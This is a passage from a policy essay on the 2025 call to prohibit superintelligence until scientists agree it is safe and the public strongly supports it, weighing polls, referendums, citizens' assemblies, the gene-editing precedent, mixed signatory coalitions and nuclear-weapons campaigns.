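Polls are cheap and quick enough to repeat every month, but they may record opinions that people formed seconds earlier. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although no other issue had gained as much importance in a year. People who seriously expected extinction would surely rank AI higher, so some of those answers must express unease more than a prediction.

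Elections have real consequences, but voters choose between candidates who disagree about taxes, abortion and much else. A victory counts as buy-in for superintelligence only if the candidates took different positions on it and voters cared. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the question of a pause. Candidates in the 2026 midterms had been more willing to support a pause on building data centres, since voters had turned sharply against having them nearby. But people who vote against data centres may be concerned about electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

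A referendum would let people vote on superintelligence separately from other issues. Voters have blocked technologies this way before. In November 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to start a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. 50.5 per cent voted no, and the station never ran. In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, which their parliament has repeatedly extended. But the United States has no national referendum, and a campaign over superintelligence would pit ordinary citizens against some of the richest companies in history. David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, warns that political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. In a vote on superintelligence, the companies selling those tools would also have their own product on the ballot.

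Citizens' assemblies try to find out what people think after they have studied a subject. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the population, and the members hear from experts, argue and vote. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global assembly, independent of governments and AI laboratories, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies to feed into international negotiations. There is a precedent for a global assembly, as 100 people met online in 2021 to discuss climate change, but governments had no duty to follow their advice and most people never heard of it.

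After several weekends with experts, an assembly's members know far more about the issue than their neighbours do. That knowledge is the assembly's strength, but it also makes the assembly a weaker measure of buy-in, because the members may no longer agree with their neighbours. Ireland dealt with this by following an assembly with a referendum. Ninety-nine randomly chosen citizens studied the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended replacing it, and in May 2018 the electorate agreed, with 66 per cent in favour. A similar process would suit superintelligence best. An assembly could examine the scientists' findings in public, and everyone could then vote on its recommendation.

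### How strong is strong?

Austria's 1978 referendum on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant shows why a bare majority would be a poor threshold. About 30,000 votes decided it, and bad weather in one province might have changed the result. Austria could have voted again, but a superintelligence might be impossible to undo. A society that keeps the prohibition can always lift it later, so there is a good argument for requiring a supermajority in two votes, some years apart, before lifting it.

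The 2025 poll suggests that a supermajority would be hard to get. If scientists declared superintelligence safe, the 34 per cent who were waiting for confirmation would join the 16 per cent who already supported it, bringing support to 50 per cent. Adding everyone in the ambiguous group would raise it to 66 per cent, just short of two-thirds. To reach three-quarters, some of the 30 per cent who answered "never" would have to change their minds. Whether the prohibition ever ends might therefore depend on how "strong" is defined.

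Even the 50 per cent figure depends on people believing the scientists. On who should decide about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette's respondents put international scientific organisations first, with national regulators close behind. But one in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

### The gene-editing precedent

Biologists have already tried a rule with the same two parts. CRISPR, a tool that researchers developed in 2012, made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen point. Most such changes affect one patient, but changes to an early embryo can pass to later generations. In December 2015 the American and Chinese science academies and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its organising committee said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and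 efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

The biologists' rule closely resembles the 2025 statement but was less restrictive. It allowed laboratory research on embryos to continue, whereas the superintelligence statement would prohibit development itself. The biologists also asked for consensus on each application, so people could approve of preventing a fatal childhood disease and still refuse to let parents choose taller children. With superintelligence, the public would have to accept or refuse its many applications together.

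The second condition lasted just over a year. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies published *Human Genome Editing*, which concluded that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases if there was no reasonable alternative and oversight was strict. The committee wanted the public to take part in continuing reassessment of the benefits and risks, but it no longer required the public to agree before the first trial. Critics such as the Canadian philosopher Françoise Baylis objected to the change.

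In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited without satisfying either of the 2015 conditions. Their father carried HIV, so he had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein the virus uses to enter cells. The girls had no medical need for the procedure, because clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV.

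Scientists condemned him almost unanimously. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and revealed that a third edited child had been born. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The norm was still new and had not stopped him, but everyone else could use it as a shared standard to judge him.

The experiment led one group to revive the demand for public consensus. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including two of CRISPR's pioneers, called in *Nature* for a temporary moratorium. Under their proposal, a country could afterwards allow a particular use only if it had found broad societal consensus at home. They said this meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority, and that national authorities would have to judge it, as governments already do on other difficult questions.

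The official bodies, by contrast, did not require public agreement. The organisers of the second summit, held in Hong Kong days after He Jiankui's announcement, called his work "deeply disturbing" but thought it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials of heritable editing. Their criteria included "attention to societal effects". In 2020 an international commission of the American academies and the Royal Society recommended "extensive societal dialogue" before any country decided whether to permit heritable editing. The organisers of the third summit, held in London in 2023, still found it unacceptable and thought public discussion important.

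In eight years, "consensus" had become "dialogue". This matters because a dialogue is complete once people have talked, even if most of them said no. Part of the reason for the change must be that nobody had defined societal consensus or given anyone the job of finding it, while a profession existed to work on the safety condition. The buy-in condition has the same weakness, so a government under pressure from AI companies could hold a public consultation, collect a hundred thousand comments and declare that it had obtained buy-in.

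Ordinary law proved more durable. Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that seventy-five countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions, and that no country expressly permitted it. Since late 2015, the US Congress has also barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of the procedure. Those laws don't depend on how anyone interprets "consensus", and a legislature has to vote to remove them.

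### Has any technology ever passed such a test?

Opponents of the statement can reasonably object that people never voted to approve electricity, cars or the internet, and that the world would be poorer if inventors had waited for them to do so. In vitro fertilisation strengthens the objection. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. By 1978, the year the first was born, more than half told Gallup they would consider the procedure if they couldn't conceive. People often come to approve of a technology because they have seen it work, and a prohibition that can't be lifted without their approval would deny them that experience.

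The objection is right that most technologies arrived without advance public approval. But people approved of cars and electric light by buying them, and a family that distrusted electricity could keep its candles. Nobody could opt out of living alongside a superintelligence. IVF put only a few families at risk at a time, and doctors could have stopped if the first babies had been ill. The case for asking everyone in advance is much stronger when everyone bears the risk and there may be no second attempt. People would have some basis for judging, since they would know the weaker AI systems that came before.

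Finland has met a test like this for burying nuclear waste. Its law requires a favourable safety assessment from the national regulator, the consent of the host municipality and the approval of parliament. The municipality of Eurajoki could have vetoed the Onkalo repository, but its council voted for it by 20 to 7 in 2000, and parliament approved it by 159 to 3 the next year. Eurajoki already had nuclear power stations, with the jobs and taxes they bring, and a few thousand residents are easier to consult than eight billion people. Still, the project needed both expert approval and public consent, and it got both because the law specified who had to agree.

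### What follows in each case

The two conditions can combine in four ways.

| Scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable | The public strongly supports it | What the statement implies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Legislators may lift the prohibition, but nothing obliges them to. Signatories who want a permanent ban can go on campaigning for one. |
| No | No | The prohibition stays. This was the position in December 2026. |
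| Yes | No | The prohibition stays. People may refuse a safe superintelligence because it would take their jobs, offend their religion or simply because they don't want it. |
| No | Yes | The prohibition stays. Popular demand cannot make up for missing evidence of safety. |

The public might want superintelligence before scientists agree that it can be built safely. If a company promised cures for cancer and dementia, for example, patients might not want to wait for that agreement. The signatories would still have to tell them to wait.

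The requirement for public buy-in is harder to defend in the opposite case, where superintelligence really is safe and could cure those diseases. People would die while the public made up its mind, including people in countries that had already said yes. The signatories accept this consequence, whether or not they thought about it when they signed. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, would see the delay as proof that frightened workers and threatened industries could block almost anything. There is some reason to think the delay would be short, because 34 per cent were waiting only for confirmation of safety, but the 30 per cent who said "never" would still be opposed.

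## Do non-expert signatories add to the scientists' authority or cost them some?

The case for the prohibition depends on whether anyone can control a superintelligence and on how much risk to accept. AI researchers have special authority only on the first question. On one view, the wide coalition therefore divides the work properly, because the scientists vouch for the danger and the other signatories refuse to accept it. The opposing worry is that a reader of the list can't tell which signatories are vouching for which claim.

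### What each signature is evidence of

The American political scientist Peter Haas published an influential account of expert authority in the journal *International Organization* in 1992. He defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for testing claims, and a policy aim. He argued that governments turn to such networks when they face a technical problem they don't understand. In the negotiations over pollution in the Mediterranean, countries whose ministries had given ecologists a role tended to support stronger measures.

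The members of the 2025 coalition share a policy aim, but they aren't an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because Johnnie Moore and Yoshua Bengio don't share a theory of what would go wrong or a way of testing one. On Haas's account, the non-scientists can't add to the authority that comes from knowledge, and they may make it harder for a minister to see who has it. But the scientists also have less of this authority than they might hope for, because AI researchers disagree among themselves about control.

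In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans accepted that experts acting alone lack legitimacy. But they argued that only people with relevant experience, with or without a degree, should have a say in the technical part of a decision, while the political part belongs to every citizen. One of their examples is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills in 1986. The farmers had no scientific training but knew how their flocks grazed, and government scientists made mistakes by ignoring them.

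By this test, several of the signatories who aren't AI scientists have relevant knowledge. Admiral Mullen spent his career in a service that has to keep control of very dangerous equipment while rivals try to get ahead. Beatrice Fihn's treaty campaigning and Daron Acemoğlu's work on wages are also relevant. None of them can judge whether a particular method of controlling AI would work. Stephen Fry can't either, and he has no special knowledge of how large the risk is, though like any other citizen he is entitled to refuse it.

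In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes scientists who set out a government's options from those who campaign for one of them, whom he calls issue advocates. He accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists push a policy while claiming only to report the science. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton advocated openly by signing a demand for a prohibition, and readers are unlikely to mistake a list that includes Kate Bush for a scientific finding. In that respect, the non-expert signatories make the scientists' position clearer. The 2023 extinction statement looked much more like a report from a profession, although it too contained a judgement about priorities.

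Pielke also contrasts a group facing a tornado with a group arguing about abortion. Everyone in the first group wants to survive, so a good forecast settles what to do, but no amount of data will settle the second group's argument. Extinction resembles the tornado, except that experts disagree about the forecast. The signatories' worries about work, dignity and concentrated power are more like the argument about abortion. Scientists have no special authority on those questions, so non-expert signatories can't reduce it.

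The mixed list creates a risk of double counting. Suppose a reader is undecided about whether people could control a superintelligence, and thinks any one expert has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If three experts independently conclude that people couldn't, the odds become (0.7/0.3)³, or nearly 13 to 1, and the reader should be about 93 per cent confident. If one expert reaches that conclusion, and an admiral and an actor sign because they trust the expert, the reader should stay at 70 per cent. Scientists who have persuaded each other aren't independent either, so Hinton and Bengio together count for less than two independent experts. On questions of value, though, the extra names add information. Walter Kim's signature, unlike Hinton's, is some evidence of what evangelicals might accept.

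### Do policymakers listen to mixed coalitions?

Most research on this question concerns organised groups such as businesses, unions and charities. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and checked how far each got the policy it wanted. Diverse coalitions did significantly better than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but worse on obscure issues.

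Junk argues that diverse coalitions are hard to hold together and that their members can damage one another's reputations. These drawbacks are worth accepting when politicians fear the repercussions of a decision without broad support, and pressure from rivals also gives the partners a reason to settle their differences. AI regulation attracts heavy lobbying, so the diversity of the statement's signatories probably helps it. Junk measured attention among lobbyists, so voters' low ranking of AI among their concerns doesn't change this.

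In the US Congress, most bills die because a committee never takes them up. Geoff Lorenz, a political scientist, compared more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 by counting how many different industries and causes publicly backed or opposed each one. Committees were about 9 per cent more likely to consider bills with fairly broad net support than bills with fairly narrow net support (a difference of about eighteen kinds of interest). With variety held constant, having more organisations on a side was associated with a lower probability of consideration, and campaign donations made hardly any difference.

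Lorenz suggests in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that committee chairs have little time and prefer bills that will survive later votes, so they treat varied support as a sign that a bill can pass. The pattern was stronger under divided government, when bills need support from both parties to pass. But supporters were not randomly assigned to bills, so promising bills may have attracted varied support in the first place.

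Federal agencies seem to respond to a narrower kind of diversity. Before finalising a rule, an agency must invite public comments and respond to them, and groups often sign a comment together. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) examined nearly 350 proposed rules and used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of each coalition's wording ended up in the final text. Coalitions had more influence when they mixed types of organisation, such as a company with a civil liberties group, but not when they mixed Democratic-leaning with Republican-leaning groups.

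In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar attributed this to different kinds of organisation pooling what they know and sending officials a better proposal, while partisan differences tend to get in the way. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021) reported a similar result for groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor: joining a coalition brought no influence by itself, but organisational variety and money did. Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence on rules that few people were watching. This need not conflict with Junk's apparently opposite result, because Junk asked when diversity helps, while Dwidar's finding about attention covers coalitions in general.

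Bipartisanship could still help a coalition by motivating its members. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more if they see a mix of parties as a sign that the coalition will win.

The signatories of the 2025 statement have the variety that helped in these studies, but they did little of the joint work that usually goes with it. The thirty-word statement contains no technical advice that an official could copy into a rule. Their agreement is also a weaker signal than a lobbying coalition's. When a business and a charity agree on a detailed proposal, lawmakers take notice partly because reaching agreement was hard. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice didn't have to bargain with each other, since each signed a finished sentence. They also signed as individuals, so a committee chair can't assume that an organisation with members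 in the district backs either of them.

### What happens to scientists who take sides

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether campaigning damages a scientist's credibility. They showed American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of several Facebook posts in which he only discussed new evidence, urged action, or backed a particular policy. According to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article by one of the researchers in The Conversation, people found Wilson about as credible when he called for action on climate change, or for lower emissions from coal-fired power stations, as when he kept to the evidence. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in scientists generally did not noticeably fall. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates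 Without Losing Credibility* gives the sample as 1,235 people and quotes the team's conclusion that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to campaign.

Members of the same group then tested four issues with 2,453 Americans. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) compared scientists who only gave information with scientists who also backed a solution. According to the revised figures in the *Correction* (2019), backing a controversial measure against flu lowered the scientist's credibility (an estimated effect of −0.38), while backing a controversial response to severe weather raised it (+0.26). On climate change the effect was almost zero. People apparently react more to the policy than to the scientist's campaigning. That is fairly good news for Hinton and Bengio, because few voters reject the prohibition when they read it.

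Party politics is far more dangerous to scientists' authority. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effect on 4,260 American adults the following summer. A random half read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for one short text.

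Zhang also offered all participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID. About 37 per cent of the Trump supporters in the control group asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. Reading about it also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 standard deviations on knowledge and 0.16 on impartiality. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate.

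Zhang sees no conflict with Kotcher's results, because recommending a policy is a milder form of advocacy than telling people how to vote. Zhang's experiment measured reactions only once, so nobody knows how long the distrust lasted.

The superintelligence statement is much closer to Wilson's posts than to *Nature*'s editorial, since it asks for a policy and names no candidate. But Wilson posted alone, while the AI scientists signed with politicians. Zhang found that *Nature*'s endorsement did two to three times as much damage among Trump supporters who hadn't expected it as among those who had been sure of it. A Democrat who admires Hinton and is surprised to see his name alongside Bannon's might react similarly. The unwelcome news for Trump supporters, though, was that *Nature* had joined the other side, and a list with both Bannon and Rice on it doesn't show which side Hinton is on.

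### Disliked politicians, celebrities and clergy

A disliked endorser may reduce support for a policy more than a liked one increases it. In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Stephen Nicholson reported survey experiments from the 2008 presidential election in which some respondents learned that John McCain or Barack Obama supported a policy. Respondents became less favourable to the policy when the opposing candidate supported it, but no more favourable when their own candidate did. George W. Bush's support likewise lowered Democrats' support without raising Republicans'. Politicians had this effect more than party labels did.

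An experiment from the pandemic comes closer to a mixed list. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) asked 14,946 Americans in October 2020 how likely they would be to take a free COVID vaccine. Some respondents read that a particular person or group had endorsed it, while a control group read no mention of an endorser. About two-thirds of the control group said they were likely to take it. The researchers repeated the experiment in spring 2021 with 7,249 unvaccinated people.

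| Endorser | Respondents | Change in the share likely to get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Fauci, government scientist | All adults, October 2020 | +5.5 points |
| Donald Trump | All adults, October 2020 | −9.2 points, with Democrats most put off |
| Trump and Fauci together | All adults, October 2020 | No clear change |
| Joe Biden | Unvaccinated adults, spring 2021 | −9.7 points |
| Barack Obama | Unvaccinated adults, spring 2021 | −10.9 points |
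| LeBron James, basketball player; Jorge Ramos, news anchor | Unvaccinated adults, spring 2021 | No gain |

Pairing Fauci with Trump cancelled both the benefit that Fauci brought alone and the damage that Trump did alone, including the split between the parties. If the same thing happened with the statement, appearing together would make the scientists less persuasive and the politicians less divisive.

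But the comparison is loose. Trump was weeks from an election and had reasons to want a vaccine quickly, so his endorsement may have made people suspect that officials had cut corners. Baxter-King and colleagues measured intentions to vaccinate, not whether people trusted Fauci less after seeing him paired with Trump. The respondents in 2021 were no longer a cross-section of the public.

Plain information sometimes worked better than any endorser. When the same researchers told vaccinated adults about an expected winter surge and what a booster could do, the share who intended to get one rose by 8 points, about equally among Democrats and Republicans. Some of their other messages had no effect, but none of the information they tested widened the gap between the parties. The superintelligence statement gives readers many names and very little evidence. Judging by these results, more evidence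 and fewer names would persuade the public better.

Celebrities seem better at spreading a message than at changing minds. For *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), Vivi Alatas and colleagues persuaded 46 Indonesian celebrities and organisations, with a total of 7.8 million followers, to let the researchers tweet in support of vaccination from their accounts. Users were far more likely to like or retweet a message when they could see that a celebrity had written it, and less likely to do so when it cited a source. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that the campaign changed anyone's beliefs. Spreading a message may still be enough to create common knowledge.

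The evidence on religious messengers is mixed. The October 2020 experiment included endorsements from religious leaders, but only Fauci's endorsement worked as intended across all audiences. In *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts among American Christians* (2021), James Chu, Sophia Pink and Robb Willer showed 1,765 unvaccinated Christians an appeal from Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health. Those who also learned that Collins and many other medical experts were religious trusted medical experts more and were more willing to get vaccinated. The effect was strongest among the most devout.

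Collins was both an expert and a fellow believer, whereas Kim and Moore can only vouch for AI scientists from outside the field. Still, his example is the best reason to think that a non-expert signatory could raise the scientists' standing among people inclined to doubt them.

### How much of this applies to AI?

No published experiment appears to have tested how seeing a mixed list like this one affects people's trust in the scientists. Recent work on AI risk has concentrated on the message. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read packets about AI that used either human-like or mechanical language, with a separate "doomsday" packet about severe risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk. Neither compares one messenger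 with another. Researchers who compared messengers for claims about AI's environmental effects found that it hardly mattered whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist, but both are respectable professions with no party affiliation.

The most alarming results above come from subjects on which Americans had already taken sides, such as presidential candidates and, by late 2020, COVID. They have not yet done so on AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that opinion on AI was not polarised in a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, which ended six days before the statement appeared. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 24 per cent thought she would have done "about the same" on AI regulation, more than on any other issue. A disliked name should therefore do less harm to the statement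 than it did to vaccines. The Wisconsin survey did find a partisan gap in trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, so a list of scientists alone would not have been politically neutral either.

Early endorsements also matter because the parties have not yet taken sides. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of American legislators, attributes their early bipartisan support for AI policy partly to the absence of established partisan cues. If the first famous politicians to demand a ban on superintelligence had all been Democrats, many Republicans might have opposed it for that reason alone. Having Bannon and Glenn Beck on the list could therefore be useful even if they never persuaded any voters. Nobody has tested whether a mixed list delays polarisation, but this is a more promising argument for breadth than the hope that famous signatories will win over their admirers.

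### A Republican, a Democrat and a senator read the list

Suppose a Republican who likes Bannon and dislikes Rice and a Democrat with the opposite preferences both read the top of the statement's front page. If they saw only Hinton's and Bengio's names there, Kotcher's results suggest that the call for a prohibition would do little to reduce either reader's trust in the scientists, though the Republican might trust them less to begin with.

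Nicholson's results suggest that adding Rice would repel the Republican and have no effect on the Democrat, who was already on her side. The Republican might also begin to suspect that the scientists are working for the Democrats, the suspicion that did so much damage in Zhang's experiment.

Adding Bannon's name changes what Rice's name suggests, because people often use names as clues to what a policy is about. The Republican took Rice's name to mean that this was a Democratic scheme, an explanation that no longer works once Bannon has signed too. The Democrat might have dismissed a list headed by Bannon, but Rice's name is a reason to keep reading. If the effects of the two names simply added up, Bannon would repel the Democrat without winning back the Republican, and both would be cooler towards the prohibition than if no politician had signed.

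The pairing of Trump with Fauci fits this second account better, since it removed the split between the parties. Both readers will most likely end up about as convinced as they would have been by the scientists alone, or perhaps a little less, and closer together than if only one of the politicians had signed. Bannon and Rice are less prominent than the presidents and candidates in the experiments, so these effects should be smaller. Some readers, such as a free-market Republican who can't stand Bannon's populism, will dislike both, and for them the two names only reduce the scientists' authority.

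A Republican senator, who may already think that superintelligence is dangerous, reads the list to judge who will attack a vote to restrict it. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) sets out a theory that legislators and their staff save effort by judging a coalition's credibility instead of studying its arguments. Bannon and Beck are the most useful names to this senator, because their admirers on the populist right would find it awkward to attack the vote. Rice's name offers no protection in a Republican primary, but it suggests that a bill could attract Democratic votes. Lorenz likewise thinks that a varied coalition can give wavering senators political cover. To a Democratic senator, Rice's name would offer the protection, while Bannon's and Beck's would suggest that the bill could attract Republican votes.

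Federal agency officials do not face primaries and, on Dwidar's evidence, would gain nothing from the signatories' mix of parties. The mix is somewhat useful to elected politicians even if it does not change what voters think of the scientists, but it is less useful than it looks. Bannon signed only one sentence and can still denounce any bill that claims to implement it, so a careful senator would consult him before relying on his signature.

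## Did earlier weapons norms gain or lose when they spread beyond experts?

Earlier campaigns against weapons usually gained influence when they spread beyond experts. The atomic scientists who campaigned on their own in 1945 did not change how the United States used the bomb. Campaigns that included parents, churches and entertainers helped end most open-air nuclear tests and won a treaty against landmines. Their demands stayed surprisingly precise. The losses mostly came later, when governments granted enough of a demand to calm the public but continued the activities they cared about, or stayed out of the treaty.

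| Campaign | Who carried it | What they asked for | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report and Szilard's petition, 1945 | Atomic scientists, in secret | No surprise atomic attack on Japan; international control of the bomb | Neither |
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash, from 1955 | Eminent scientists of opposed politics | Governments that settle disputes without war | Private contacts between East and West |
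| Test-ban campaign, 1957–63 | Scientists, parents, doctors, entertainers | An end to nuclear testing | An end to American, Soviet and British tests above ground |
| Nuclear Freeze, 1980–84 | A mass membership, churches, town meetings | A halt to testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons | A non-binding vote in the House and, arguably, a return to arms talks |
| Landmine campaign, 1992–97 | More than a thousand organisations, survivors, retired generals, a princess | A total ban | A total ban that the United States, Russia and China never joined |
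| Nuclear prohibition campaign, 2007–17 | Campaigners and governments without nuclear weapons | A total ban | A total ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined |

### Scientists on their own

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic bomb test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the US Secretary of War *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which predicted that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would start an arms race. Vaynman (2005) recounts that the scientists wanted the government to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range policy and to aim for an agreement on international control. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place, and suggested that countries could later control it by rationing uranium ore. Scher and colleagues now propose a similar way to control AI, by tracking chips.

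In the preamble to *The Franck Report*, the committee's members wrote that they "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". But Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and his advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, found the report unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). The government's own scientific panel concluded that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Officials who wanted to use the bomb therefore had experts on their side too. Even in Chicago, a poll of 150 scientists that July found that 23 favoured whatever use was most effective militarily, while 69 favoured a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender.

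In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 co-signers asked Harry Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Truman almost certainly never saw the petition. In *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), Szilard explained that an earlier draft rested on "purely moral considerations" because a short petition could not deal properly with arguments about expediency.

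The scientists could not appeal to the public because the bomb was secret, and the public might not have helped them anyway. Tannenwald (2005) reports in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that about 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombing.

After the war, the scientists took their case to the public. Meyer's *How to Save the World*, a study of citizen campaigns on nuclear weapons, explains such moves with the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's idea that people who are losing an argument have an interest in bringing in more participants. Veterans of the Manhattan Project formed what became the Federation of American Scientists, and Albert Einstein wanted to carry the facts of atomic energy "to the village square". In 1946 Congress put the American programme under a civilian commission, but international control never came. The Future of Life Institute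 followed a similar path when it turned to people outside the field after its 2023 letter failed to stop the AI companies.

### Famous names from both sides of the Cold War

A campaign can attract millions of people and still be too narrow politically. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm petition for a ban on atomic weapons. Tannenwald writes that 500 million people quickly signed it, and that it appealed to people around the world even though it also served the Soviet Union's strategy of discrediting American weapons. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear Protest Movements* reports that the American public often confused independent disarmament groups with their communist-led rivals, and that the independent groups shrank as the Cold War worsened. Their demand was no less precise than before, but people had come to associate it with Moscow.

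Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, tried to avoid this in 1955 by looking for signatories with opposing politics. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto had eleven, including Russell, and eight of them were Nobel laureates in science. Among them were Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the communist president of the World Peace Council, and scientists with no sympathy for communism. The signatories urged governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle all disputes peacefully. These demands were much vaguer than the 2025 statement, because nobody could have checked on a given day whether a government was complying.

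More precise discussion came later, in private. In 1957, twenty-two participants from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences continued through the Cold War and gave scientists from both blocs a place to discuss how to detect underground explosions or why missile defences might speed up the arms race. Participants credit these talks with helping to make the treaties of 1963 and 1972 possible. The talks' contribution is hard to measure because the meetings were confidential and governments had other reasons to sign. The International Dialogues on AI Safety do similar work today, which suggests that a simple public appeal need not replace detailed expert talks.

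### Fallout and baby teeth

The campaign against nuclear testing attracted people who had never thought about strategy, because fallout was getting into their food. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Tests also spread strontium-90, a radioactive substance that bones and teeth absorb in place of calcium. Children took it in through milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass.

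The chemist Linus Pauling started with experts. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists calling for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear weapons. Many of them had expertise on the harm radiation does, but not on whether the Soviet Union would cheat on an agreement.

In St Louis, scientists and local residents began asking families that same year to send in their children's milk teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. The first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed that strontium-90 rose steadily in children born during the 1950s. The families had no scientific training, but they supplied evidence that the scientists could not have gathered without them. Signing a statement about superintelligence adds no such evidence.

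The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) reached a still wider public from 1957 onwards with newspaper advertisements, rallies and a Hollywood branch. Its best-known advertisement, in 1962, showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock looking down anxiously at a small girl. Millions of parents had brought up their babies with Spock's book, though he was no expert on weapons. SANE's breadth also caused trouble. In 1960, after a senator accused it of harbouring communists, its leaders excluded them, and many other members left in protest. Meyer describes a more successful way of handling disagreement, in which SANE kept to conventional politics and left more confrontational methods to a separate group, the Committee for Non-violent Action.

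In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The campaign against testing helped bring this about, but so did the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both superpowers the previous October, and their shared wish to slow the spread of the bomb to other countries. President Kennedy considered public support important and helped Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, organise a citizens' committee to press for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

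The treaty was precise, because nobody could hide an explosion in the open air for long. But the campaigners did not get the rest of what they demanded. The treaty still allowed underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell such tests from earthquakes. Meyer points out that the number of tests went up after 1963. Most parents had joined the campaign because of fallout in milk, and they had little reason to stay once the fallout stopped.

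The superintelligence coalition could lose supporters in the same way, to laws that would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. A law that protected children from chatbots would address much of what Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about when he signed, and one that compensated displaced workers might satisfy some of Steve Bannon's audience.

### The Freeze

In 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. The idea was short enough to fit on a badge, and it spread faster than any earlier nuclear campaign. In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn ten states held referendums on a freeze, and voters in nine of them approved it.

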